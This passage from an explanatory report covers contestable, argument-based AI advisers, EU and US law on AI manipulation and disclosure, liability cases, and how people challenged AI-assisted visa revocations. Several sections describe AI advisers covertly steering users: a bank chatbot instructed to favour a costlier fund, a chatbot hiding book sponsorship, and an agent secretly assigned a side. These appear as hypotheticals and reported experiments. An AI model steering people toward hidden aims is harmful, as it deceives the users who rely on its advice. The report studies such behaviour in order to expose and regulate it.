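But the woman knows that her son wants to start much sooner, so she removes the second support. The combined support falls to 0.5, which is 0.1 less than the attack. The final score becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the recommendation no longer holds.

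She could also have kept the argument and lowered its score. At 0.2, support and attack would both equal 0.6, and the recommendation would be exactly at the threshold. She therefore learns that the recommendation depends on whether the ten-year argument deserves more or less than half its original score, which she would not have learned from a paragraph of prose.

A user can also revise the advice by adding an argument. After striking out the support, the woman might object to the attack on the grounds that she could move the money gradually into the steady fund before the training starts. If this objection scores 0.5, the attack weakens from 0.6 to 0.3 and the recommendation recovers to 0.60.

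Freedman and colleagues prove that adding an argument for the recommendation, or raising such an argument's score, can't lower the final score, and that adding an argument against it, or raising that argument's score, can't raise the final score. An ordinary chatbot doesn't guarantee that its advice will respond to a user's changes in this way.

Even with the guarantee, some corrections have no effect. If one attack scores 1, the combined attack is 1 whatever the others score, so a user could refute a second attack and see no change. Freedman and colleagues note that a different rule, quadratic energy, satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee.

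People may also accept that an argument is true but think it matters less than the advice assumes. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* handles this by giving each link its own weight. If the woman has other savings, she could halve the weight of the link from the attack to the recommendation, so that the 0.6 counts as only 0.3. The paper also presents a method that starts from the result someone wants and works out how to change the weights to reach it. This could show a user what she would have to believe for the other fund to be the better choice, but it could also help someone justify a decision they had already made. The researchers tested the method on artificial graphs, so their results don't show how people would use it.

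### When a language model writes the arguments

People used to write the arguments and rules for argumentation systems by hand, which limited the systems' use. Freedman and colleagues use a language model instead. Their system first prompts the model for a short argument for a claim and one against it, though the model may return that there isn't a convincing one. It then prompts the model for a confidence rating for each argument and uses these ratings as base scores. Finally, a separate program applies DF-QuAD and classifies the claim as true if its final score is above 0.5. In a deeper version, the model also generates arguments for and against each of the first two arguments, which makes seven arguments including the claim.

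The researchers tested this on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set covered common misconceptions, another required several steps of reasoning, and the third came from medical board exams. They compared the system with asking the model directly, asking it for a confidence score, and asking it to reason step by step. The table gives the accuracy of two OpenAI models, using the version of the system with one argument on each side.

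| Claims and model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Arguments, with the claim starting at 0.5 | Arguments, with the model scoring the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| Several steps, GPT-4o mini | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| Medical exams, GPT-4o mini | 74% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| Medical exams, GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that the argumentative system performs about as well as step-by-step reasoning. This conclusion is fair when the model also gives the claim itself a starting score. When the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, the arguments alone decide the result, and accuracy is 4 to 12 points lower than for direct answers.

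Much of the better version's accuracy therefore comes from the starting score the model gives the claim. The model gives no reasons for that score, which makes the advice harder to revise. If the risky fund had started at 0.7 instead of 0.5, it would still have scored 0.63 after the woman struck out the false argument. She could change the starting score too, but the diagram wouldn't show why it was 0.7. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might write arguments good enough to close the gap in accuracy.

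Freedman and colleagues call the diagram a faithful explanation because the verdict is calculated from it. The diagram does faithfully explain how the scores lead to the verdict, but it doesn't explain why the model chose those arguments or gave one of them a score of 0.6.

### Correcting one answer or the whole method

In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the system classified a true claim as false because the model had given a fallacious attack a score of 0.9. Lowering the score to 0.5 corrected the answer, but only for that claim. The next time someone asks a similar question, the model writes new arguments and may repeat the fallacy.

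*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* presents ArgEval, a system that carries corrections over to later cases. A language model reads policy documents, lists the possible decisions and builds a general argument diagram for each one. It also records when each argument applies. For example, an argument against brain surgery might apply only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient is too frail. For each new case, the model extracts the relevant facts, and a program removes the arguments that don't apply and scores the rest. Because every case uses the same diagrams, changing an argument affects all later cases to which it applies.

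The researchers tested ArgEval on treatment advice for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They used four clinical guidelines, nine treatments and 360 invented patients, who covered every combination of a few ages, tumour locations and other characteristics. A cancer specialist helped write the rules for whether each treatment was "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended". With one language model, the eight versions of ArgEval matched these labels 44 to 85 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the model alone. With another, they matched 63 to 88 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the model alone. Performance depended heavily on details such as how many layers of arguments the diagrams had.

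To test a correction, the researchers took a version that was right 80.1 percent of the time and looked at one patient. For this patient, it had ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy, both unsuitable, above a drug that was a possible treatment. The researchers slightly adjusted the scores of the arguments about radiotherapy. They also reworded two descriptions so that the model would count a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, against surgery. After these changes, accuracy across all the patients rose to 87.8 percent, or about 250 more correct labels out of 3,240. This matched the accuracy of the language model on its own.

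This shows that correcting one case can improve advice on others, but the test made a large improvement likely. A third of the invented patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so a single misunderstanding had affected many of them. The researchers also only had to move the score for radiotherapy just below 0.5 to change the advice to "not recommended", and many other patients may have had scores close to that threshold. Real patients differ in more ways, and a doctor correcting the system wouldn't have a list of correct answers to work from.

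A mistaken correction would spread just as easily. If a doctor wrongly weakened an argument against surgery, the system could give worse advice about patients she had never met, who would not know about the change. With Freedman and colleagues' system, her mistake would affect only the case she was working on. A hospital that used shared diagrams could reduce the danger by testing each change on past cases first, having a second doctor approve it, and keeping the old version.

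### Where slant can still enter

DF-QuAD treats all arguments alike, but a person or a program has to supply the arguments and their scores. If the bank tells its chatbot to favour the risky fund, the model could score the attack at 0.4 instead of 0.6. The fund would then score 0.65 at first and 0.55 after the woman struck out the false support, so the chatbot would still recommend it even though she had properly corrected a real mistake.

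The model could also count one reason twice. Suppose it lists "the fund has grown faster" and "the fund has beaten its rival" as separate supports of 0.5, although both describe the same past performance. Every argument on the screen is true, but the two supports together come to 0.75, so the recommendation still stands after the woman's correction, with a score of 0.575.

Double-counting can happen without intent to mislead. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for building arguments from documents and illustrates it with research on a redesigned cancer therapy. The system finds 16 pieces of evidence for the claim that the therapy helps patients and four against it. But 12 of the 16 come from four studies in mice, and a large trial in patients found no added benefit. DF-QuAD would treat the 16 supports as independent, so even if each scored only 0.2, it would combine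 them into a support score of 0.97.

GroundWork also shows the unstated assumptions that connect evidence to a claim. In the cancer example, no paper contains the claim that results in mice predict results in patients, so the system marks that step as an inference that the researcher can question. Similarly, the argument that the risky fund has grown faster depends on past growth continuing. The woman might accept the growth figures but reject that assumption, which the simpler diagram leaves out.

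Missing options are harder to correct than flawed arguments. If the bank's chatbot compares only its own two funds, the woman can edit every argument without learning that a competitor sells a cheaper fund. ArgEval takes its options from policy documents, so whoever chooses the documents largely decides which options appear. Even Miller's skin tool drops conditions it rates as unlikely before the doctor compares the rest.

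A model's scores may be unreliable even when nobody is trying to slant them. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) tested how well language models ranked arguments in real debates, using a formal scoring rule as the standard. The results depended heavily on the length of the debate, the order of the arguments and the size of the model. The models had to work out which arguments supported or attacked which others, so they may do better when scoring one argument at a time. But a small error can still change the verdict in a close case. If the model had scored the attack in the savings example at 0.75 instead of 0.6, the risky fund would have fallen below the threshold before the woman changed anything. An adviser could score the arguments several times and report how often the verdict changes.

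A diagram at least gives users and auditors something specific to check. The woman could ask for the same diagram for the steady fund and see whether the chatbot scores similar risks the same way. An auditor could search thousands of diagrams to find out how often the chatbot mentions fees. Ordinary conversations would be much harder to check this way because someone would first have to identify the arguments and judge how much weight the chatbot gave them.

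### When the user is wrong

A system that accepts corrections will also accept bad ones. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turned the argumentative approach into a public website where people can change an argument's score with a slider, add arguments or upload documents. A user who has already decided to buy the risky fund can move the sliders until the score favours buying it. DF-QuAD's guarantee makes this easier, because the score moves in the expected direction whether or not the user has a good reason for the change.

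This resembles sycophancy, except that a diagram can keep a record of who changed what. GroundWork stores the arguments it extracted from documents separately from the user's working copy, and records whether each argument came from a document or was added later. Its language model can propose changes, but these enter the working copy only if the user accepts them. A colleague reviewing the decision could see that someone had raised a score and ask why. This helps only if somebody reviews the decision, which is unlikely when a person is choosing her own savings fund.

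Experts can also make bad corrections, and an editable diagram would make it easy for them to discount advice they disagree with. One safeguard would be to keep the original score on screen beside the revised one. Another would be to ask for the strongest argument against each change before applying it, which is close to what the best trainee anaesthetists did by themselves.

### Can people follow the diagrams?

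The savings example has only four boxes, including the recommendation. Dejl and colleagues let users ask for up to four supports and four attacks for each argument, over one or two layers, so a single claim could have up to 72 arguments beneath it. The researchers stopped at two layers to avoid overloading people, but 72 arguments is still far more than most people would read. Freedman and colleagues suggest showing users only the arguments with the most influence on the result. This would help, but the program's selection could hide a problem elsewhere in the diagram.

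Scores could also make people fixate on the top-ranked option, which evaluative AI was supposed to prevent. Yin and colleagues, who include Miller, propose using argument diagrams to rank the options. In their medical illustration, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a drug that opens the airways scores 0.31. They regard the ranking as the system's view of the evidence, and leave the decision to the doctor. But Miller had warned in the original paper that showing probabilities could cause this kind of fixation, and scores might do the same. Yin and colleagues also say it is unclear whether existing methods keep a ranking stable when the evidence changes slightly. An adviser could hide the scores until the decision-maker has read the arguments, though nobody seems to have tested this.

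There is little evidence on whether people make better decisions with such systems. Le and colleagues' experiments support showing evidence for and against each option, but they didn't test editable diagrams. No published experiment seems to have measured how well people decide with an argumentative language model. Freedman and colleagues planned to test theirs with people, *ArgLLM-App* reports no user study, and the paper on ArgEval leaves a user study to future work. The accuracy figures for these systems therefore measure the program's conclusions, either unaided or after its designers corrected it.

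Vink and colleagues showed GroundWork to four experts, in consulting, product development, law and immunology. The experts distinguished between what a piece of evidence contributes to an argument and how much they would trust it, which depended on factors such as its source and age. A single base score mixes the two. The researchers also found that a fixed structure sometimes conflicted with the more flexible ways professionals reason. Because the study had four participants, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, it can reveal problems with the design but can't show whether it improves decisions.

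The clearest benefit in the GroundWork paper comes from a scenario the researchers wrote, in which a lawyer examines whether the US Air Force's failure to report a man's criminal record led to a mass shooting. When she temporarily sets aside everything from an inspector general's report, half of the supporting evidence disappears, so she can see how much of the case rests on that one source. She could have asked a chatbot the same question, but would have had to trust that its answer left out the report everywhere.

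Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether inspecting and correcting arguments saves time compared with working alone, and how easily people can find the mistakes. An experiment could address both questions by giving people the same flawed advice as prose or as a diagram. Some versions would contain a false argument, and others would omit an important one. People would probably find the false argument more easily in the diagram, where they can check each claim separately. It is less clear that they would notice a missing argument, and a neat diagram with arguments on both sides might make them less likely to look for one.

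## What does the law demand of AI advisers, and who answers for bad advice?

No general law makes a bank set out its chatbot's arguments or let customers correct them. European Union law bans the most harmful manipulation and requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI, and its older consumer rules cover undisclosed advertising. The United States relies mainly on its general law against deception and on laws that vary by state. When advice goes wrong, the organisation that offered it is usually the easiest to hold responsible, though this is harder if everything the chatbot wrote was true.

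### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people into decisions likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out the conditions, all of which a practice must meet for the ban to apply. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

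The first condition is that the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, such as flashing an image too quickly to notice. The European Commission also lists misdirection as subliminal, where drawing attention to one thing makes people miss another. Manipulative techniques are designed to influence behaviour in ways that undermine free choice, often by exploiting a bias. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

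The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully", because a model can learn to manipulate from its training data or from human ratings. The ban is therefore wider than Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which requires someone to intend the influence to be hidden. It also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so a chatbot that openly makes a customer feel guilty may still violate it. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider took suitable precautions. Invented facts may also fall outside it if the provider warned users about them and added safeguards.

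The technique must then materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently. The European Commission considers a decision informed only if the person knows the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Regulators normally assess the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but they can look at a particular person when the manipulation is personalised. They don't have to prove that the system has already changed anyone's decision if scientific evidence indicates that it is likely to. Experiments like those on book shoppers could therefore help a regulator's case.

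Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can fall on someone else, such as the saver's son. The European Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

### A book and an investment

Suppose a shop in the EU used the chatbot that, in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, promoted certain books and hid its intent. A regulator could argue that its slanted descriptions were manipulative or misleading, and that they impaired informed choice, since shoppers chose promoted books about 14 percentage points more often than with a neutral chatbot. The case would almost certainly fail to show enough harm, because the books cost $7.40 on average.

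Having many customers probably wouldn't change this. Scale counts towards significance, but the European Commission also wants the effect on each person to be significant. A chatbot that steered ten million people into buying a book they would not otherwise have bought could shift $74 million in sales without breaking Article 5.

Harm from an investment can cross the threshold. The European Commission's example of financial harm is a chatbot that offers fraudulent products and causes large losses. If the bank's chatbot persuaded the woman to put her $1,000 into a fund that didn't exist, the technique would be deceptive, and losing the money could prevent her son from training. Whether the loss was significant would still depend on her circumstances.

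A genuine fund that is worse for her is a harder case. The risky fund in the savings example charges 0.7 percentage points a year more than the steady one, or about $7 on $1,000. That is probably too little harm to count, although the same steering would cost someone with $100,000 about $700 a year. If the fund lost half its value just before the training began, the harm would be more serious, but the bank could blame the market. The European Commission excludes harm from outside factors that a provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee. A regulator could reply that a bank should foresee a sharp fall when it sells a risky fund to someone with a fixed deadline.

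The harm condition also means that a chatbot with a concealed sales target escapes the ban if the likely harm is small, even though the European Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about the AI system's objectives. Other laws may still forbid the practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold as high and some of its elements as highly subjective. Another post in the series reports that as of early 2026, about a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement.

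### What a chatbot has to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. This duty applies whether or not the system counts as high-risk. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that AI-generated text, images, audio and video must also carry a mark that machines can detect. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system reads their emotions. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

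The AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Article 50 began to apply six days later.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
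| Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not investment advice, so even in 2028 these duties would not cover a chatbot that only recommends funds.

Under Article 50, the bank could no longer sign its chatbot's messages "Anna, savings team" and let the woman think Anna was a person. A notice buried in the terms of service would not be enough, according to Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*, which covers the draft guidelines of May 2026. Under the same draft, providers should have AI agents identify themselves wherever they are likely to interact with a person. The final guidelines came out on 20 July 2026, and Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* describes them as non-binding but intended to shape enforcement.

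But this notice would not tell the woman that the chatbot was promoting the risky fund, or that the bank earned more from it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, revealing the chatbot's instructions weakened its influence, but an AI label did not. Article 50 requires the label but not disclosure of the instructions, so it helps against impersonation and faked recordings but probably does little against an adviser with a hidden aim.

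### Rules that reach a hidden sponsor

EU consumer law could cover the promoted book. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses to mislead or pressure consumers, and the European Commission notes that it doesn't require significant harm. Such a practice is unlawful if it is likely to make an average consumer buy something she wouldn't otherwise have bought. A business can break the rule even with accurate information if it presents the information in a misleading way.

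The directive also treats a failure to reveal commercial intent as misleading when the intent isn't clear from the context and the omission is likely to affect a purchase. Another of its rules always forbids search results that hide payment for a higher ranking. A court might hesitate to call a chatbot's suggestions "search results", but the rule on commercial intent should still apply to them.

A "Sponsored" label could help a seller comply with the law without helping the customer much, since labels barely protected the book shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' study. A customer might argue that the surrounding text was misleading despite the label. The EU's highest court made this argument a little easier in November 2024, when it held in the Compass Banca case that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's judgement. A national court or regulator would still have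 to decide whether a particular chatbot had broken the law.

The directive protects only consumers who deal with businesses. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment were acting as professionals, so if an agent covertly steered them, they would have to rely on some other rule, such as a term in their contract with its provider. Article 5 covers professionals too, but only when significant harm is likely.

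The Digital Services Act, another EU law, bans online platforms from using designs that deceive or manipulate their users. Platforms must also be transparent about advertising and how their systems recommend content, and the largest platforms and search engines must assess wider risks from these systems. A bank's own chatbot usually won't be an online platform, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the design ban applies only where the EU's data protection law does not. That law requires companies to use personal data fairly, and European data protection authorities regard some nudging as unfair. The law might therefore apply to a chatbot that used the woman's spending history to find when she was easiest to persuade.

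The European Commission has also promised a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law. In June 2026, Commissioner Michael McGrath said he would propose it before the end of the year, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026*. In *Digital Fairness Act and Digital Omnibus*, the law firm Taylor Wessing forecasts that the proposal will address addictive design, paid influencers and chatbot transparency, and that negotiations will continue into 2027. The proposal therefore offers no protection yet, and its final text could be narrower.

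### American law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Since 1983, the agency has treated a practice as deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choice. It doesn't have to show that the company intended to deceive. A chatbot that claims to compare products impartially while favouring one whose seller pays for the preference would fit this test well.

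The FTC's guides on endorsements also call for disclosure of payments that an audience wouldn't expect. In a non-binding 2023 post, FTC staff applied similar reasoning to generative AI and wrote that people should know when a commercial relationship leads an AI to steer them towards a product. Customers can't sue under Section 5 themselves, so they depend on the FTC to bring a case, although state consumer laws may let them sue.

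Several state laws concern whether people know they are talking to a machine. Since 2019, California has prohibited using bots to mislead people about the bots' artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Maine passed a law in 2025 against chatbots that could mislead consumers into thinking they are dealing with a human. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, adds safety duties but excludes bots used only for customer service. These laws would not require an assistant that openly identifies itself as an AI to disclose a sponsor.

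A 2025 Utah law comes closer. If a mental health chatbot promotes a product in conversation, it must identify the advertisement and disclose any business relationship behind it. The bank's customer would benefit from the same information, but the rule doesn't cover financial advice.

### Developer, organisation or professional?

In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided Moffatt v. Air Canada, an early case on bad advice from a chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, but another page on the airline's website ruled this out. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot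 accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another. This reasoning would help the bank's customer if the chatbot misstated a fee. It would help her less if the chatbot got every fee right but praised one fund and described the other flatly. Moffatt only had to point to a wrong sentence, but she would have to show that the overall impression was misleading and that it changed her choice. His case is not a binding precedent, even in British Columbia.

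Professionals who rely on AI can be responsible for what they pass on. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The fine was fair because the lawyers could have looked up the cases. The analysts in the coin-flip experiment had no comparable way to find out that their agent had been assigned a side. A client could reasonably expect them to check the agent's calculations and consider other methods, but not to discover a hidden instruction.

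Claims against developers have had mixed results. In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused the host of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. The warnings counted against Walters even though he had never seen them, because the court had to decide how a reader would have understood the text.

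In the same month, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims against the maker of Character.AI go ahead. Her son had died by suicide after long conversations with one of its chatbots. The judge allowed her to argue that the app was a defective product, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. The case involved a companion rather than an adviser, so it is relevant mainly because a court was willing to treat a chatbot's design as a possible defect.

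The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under it for injury, property damage and loss of data, but not for purely financial losses. Someone injured by faulty medical advice from an AI might have a claim, while a saver who lost money in a bad fund would need to rely on contract law, financial regulation or national negligence rules.

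The AI Act divides responsibility according to control. The European Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation and to exclude prohibited uses in their contracts, while the organisations that deploy a system must not bypass those safeguards. By this logic, the bank should answer for an instruction to push the risky fund, and the developer should answer for a preference that the model acquired in training. But a customer sees only the reply and can't tell whether an instruction or a trained preference caused it. She would find it easier to claim against the bank and leave the bank to recover its losses from the developer.

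Macleod and Austin, in *Seeing the System*, show that many people can shape a single piece of advice. They studied Caddy, an AI tool that helps staff at Citizens Advice, a British charity, answer questions about benefits and other problems. Developers configure its prompts, product leads influence which sources it uses, a retrieval system ranks those sources, and supervisors review difficult cases. The adviser who approves the answer is the most visible person in this process, but she can review it properly only if she can inspect the sources and their dates, understands the system's limits and has the power to reject its answer. Otherwise, an organisation could use her approval to blame her for advice she had little control over.

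### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and many financial advisers owe their clients a duty of loyalty and must put the client's interests ahead of their own or manage any conflict openly. Some scholars want similar duties for technology companies. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argues that companies entrusted with people's personal data should be "information fiduciaries", who may not use the data against the people it came from. A duty of loyalty would forbid the bank's chatbot to favour a fund because of its fee, even if everything it wrote was true and the customer's loss was small.

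Some EU rules already work this way. The European Commission cites the law on insurance distributors, who must act in their customers' best interests, and investment firms have a similar duty. A firm shouldn't be able to escape such a duty by using a chatbot instead of an adviser. The proposal would matter most for general assistants, which answer financial, medical and personal questions but belong to none of the professions that normally advise on them.

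A duty of loyalty also needs a standard for good advice. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose that algorithms should help people reach the decision they would make after careful thought about all the information available at the time. They define a person's error as:

Error = the choice she makes − the choice she would make after careful thought

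A standard nudge is based on the assumption that most people err in the same direction, such as by saving too little. A loyal adviser would have to consider whether a particular customer should save less, for example because she is about to be evicted.

Ludwig and colleagues take their model from Save More Tomorrow, a programme in which workers discussed their pensions with a consultant. His software usually recommended the highest contribution the plan allowed, but he had noticed that people given this advice tended to do nothing. So he asked each worker before making a recommendation, and limited the rise to 5 percent unless the worker was willing to go higher. Of the 315 employees he approached, 286 wanted his help.

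The researchers also suggest that an organisation could test such advice by giving a small random sample of users further information and suggestions, then counting how many change their minds. If the original advice had brought users close to a considered choice, fewer should change. Salvi and colleagues did something similar when they revealed which books were sponsored and let shoppers decide again. A regulator could run a similar test on a bank's customers, though people may also stick with a bad choice because they don't like to admit a mistake.

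The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. If the company earns its money from advertising, a duty to users would conflict with those duties, and courts might settle for a weak version that leaves the business model unchanged. This problem is serious for an assistant funded by advertisers and less so for one that users pay for, although even a subscription company benefits when people talk to its assistant more than they need to.

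Loyalty to the user can also harm other people. Someone quarrelling with her partner might want an assistant that takes her side, and the assistant would owe the partner no such loyalty. Lawyers face the same tension, but professional rules stop them from doing everything a client wants, and the other side can hire a lawyer too. A duty of loyalty for AI advisers would need similar limits.

Imposing a duty of loyalty on every chatbot would be excessive. Shoppers don't expect a shop assistant to recommend a rival shop, and a retailer's clearly labelled sales chatbot is in much the same position. The case for the duty is stronger when an assistant claims to compare products on the user's behalf, or does work for which a human would already owe loyalty. Even then, users would need some way to discover a breach.

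### The records an investigator would need

A single conversation rarely proves covert steering, because an honest adviser might have recommended the same fund. Macleod and Austin list records that would let someone reconstruct a piece of advice, including the question, the sources retrieved, the prompt, the model, and what the human adviser saw or edited. A regulator investigating a hidden sponsor would also need financial evidence.

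| Record | What it could help to show |
|---|---|
| Every version of the chatbot's instructions, with dates | Whether the organisation told it to favour a product |
| Sponsorship contracts, fees and staff bonuses | Who gained from the advice, and when |
| Model version and settings | Whether an update could explain a change in the advice |
| Products and documents the chatbot could search | Whether anyone left out a cheaper option |
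| Full conversations, and the choices that followed | What customers read and whether the advice changed their decisions |
| Edits and approvals by staff | Whether a professional had a real chance to catch the problem |

These records are much more useful together. Suppose the bank's chatbot goes from recommending the risky fund in 30 percent of conversations to 60 percent in the week a new fee agreement begins. If the bank also switched to a new model that week, the new model might be the cause. If the model stayed the same but someone edited its instructions, the case against the bank is much stronger. An investigator could then ask the model the same customer questions several times under both the old and new instructions, provided the developer had kept the model available.

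If the preference came from training, there may be no incriminating instruction to find. The investigator would have to compare the chatbot with other models, as Catal and colleagues did for coding agents, and look for test results or complaints that should have alerted the developer. Such records could show that the company knew about the problem, even if nobody planned it.

Keeping full conversations puts privacy at risk, because people tell advisers about their debts, illnesses and families. An organisation could remove names, limit access and delete most conversations after a fixed period, while keeping the instructions and contracts for longer. The AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed that duty along with the others. A chatbot that only recommends funds isn't on the high-risk list, so the duty won't cover it even after taking effect, and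 the bank's customer may have only her own copy of the chat to show an investigator.

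## How can people affected by an AI-advised decision contest it?

AI advice can be transparent to the person making a decision but hidden from the person the decision affects. A loan applicant may never learn that the officer who refused her had seen an AI-generated risk score. Warnings and editable argument diagrams don't help her contest the refusal if only the officer can see them.

To contest the decision effectively, she needs six things:

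- **Notice.** She learns of the decision, and that a machine advised on it.
- **Usable reasons.** "Your file shows a missed payment in March" gives her something to dispute, while "your score was too low" doesn't.
- **A channel.** She knows where to send a challenge, and can afford to.
- **A reviewer with authority.** Whoever reads it can reach a different decision.
- **A remedy.** Winning undoes the harm, including any mark on her record.
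- **Correction of the system.** The same mistake doesn't happen to the next applicant.

### Student visas in the United States

In March 2025, senior State Department officials told Axios about a programme called "Catch and Revoke" (*State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students*, 2025). The programme would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, and a post that looked "pro-Hamas" could be grounds for revoking a visa. In the United Auto Workers' *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), three unions allege that the government uses AI to search for views it dislikes. The complaint cites the Axios report as its source on the AI-assisted reviews.

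Officials' best-documented methods of choosing people were simpler. *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, relies on findings from an earlier trial about students who had protested or written about Gaza. Analysts at the Department of Homeland Security reviewed about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles people it accuses of hatred towards the United States, Israel and Jews. The analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5 percent of these people. Senior officials approved action against almost everyone whose name reached them, in a process the trial judge called "essentially frictionless".

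Many more students lost visas after a search of a crime database. DHS official Andre Watson described the search to a judge in April 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025). His staff ran just under 1.3 million students' names through the database and got over 16,000 matches. They checked the matches and sent over 6,400 names to the State Department, which revoked over 3,000 valid visas. The database includes missing persons and people who were arrested but not charged.

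In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk links about 1,400 early revocations to the AI programme, but she notes that the official explanations soon mentioned only a criminal-records check. Watson's account suggests that many of those students were in the database search instead. This uncertainty matters for anyone contesting a revocation, because a student whom a program confused with someone else needs different evidence from one whose post it misread.

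| Step | What the student learned | What the student could challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Officials search a database or review posts | Nothing | Nothing |
| DHS sends the name to the State Department | Nothing | Nothing |
| The State Department revokes the visa | Sometimes an email, sometimes nothing | Very little, because US law mostly bars courts from reviewing a single revocation |
| DHS ends the student's record | At most a line, often through the university | The termination, by suing |
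| Agents arrest the student | The legal charge | Detention and deportation, though courts disagree about where |

**Notice.** At the April hearing, a lawyer with about 125 clients in this position said that none had received a warning. Time's *Trump Abruptly Walks Back Student Visa Cancellations. Here’s What We Know* reports that students said they found out only from university staff or lawyers. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which collects documents and news reports on immigration policy, records that some students did get an email telling them to leave. It also records the case of Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student who had co-written an opinion piece in her university's newspaper. An agent testified that his superiors had decided not to tell her before her arrest that her visa had been revoked.

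People need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it effectively. Four students in Michigan found a single line in their records saying that a criminal records check had identified them "and/or" that they had lost their visas. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, none of them had ever faced a criminal charge in the United States. Because of the "and/or", they could not tell whether to dispute a police record or a visa decision. The American Institute of Physics's *Visa and immigration policy* reports that Akshar Patel, the plaintiff at the April hearing, had only a speeding ticket, which he had disclosed when he applied for his visa. If DHS had named the ticket in advance, he could have answered with a copy of his application.

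Foreign students had to sue to contest the loss of their visas or legal status. In May 2025, a federal judge barred immigration officials nationwide from arresting students or ending their legal status while a case proceeded, according to Axios' *Trump administration can't yank foreign students' visas, judge says* (2025). In March 2026, Judge Patti Saris let another case continue because it challenged the policy of revoking visas after database matches rather than any individual revocation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal*. Students could therefore challenge the policy together, even though a court might have refused to hear their individual cases.

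For people in detention, the right court could depend on where they were. In 2026, two federal appeals courts ruled that detainees' challenges must go through the deportation process, while a third let the scholar Badar Khan Suri contest his detention directly. Agents had moved Suri quickly through several states, which made it hard to know where to file.

People contesting a decision need a reviewer with the authority to overturn it. Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident and Columbia graduate, got a hearing, but the immigration judge concluded that she "lacks authority to question foreign policy determinations" by the Secretary of State. One such determination was a main ground for deporting him. Two other immigration judges ended the cases against Öztürk and another protester, Mohsen Mahdawi, and the administration later fired both judges. They were still on probation, and the timing doesn't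 prove they were fired for their rulings, but a reviewer who could lose her job over a ruling has less independence than the law seems to give her.

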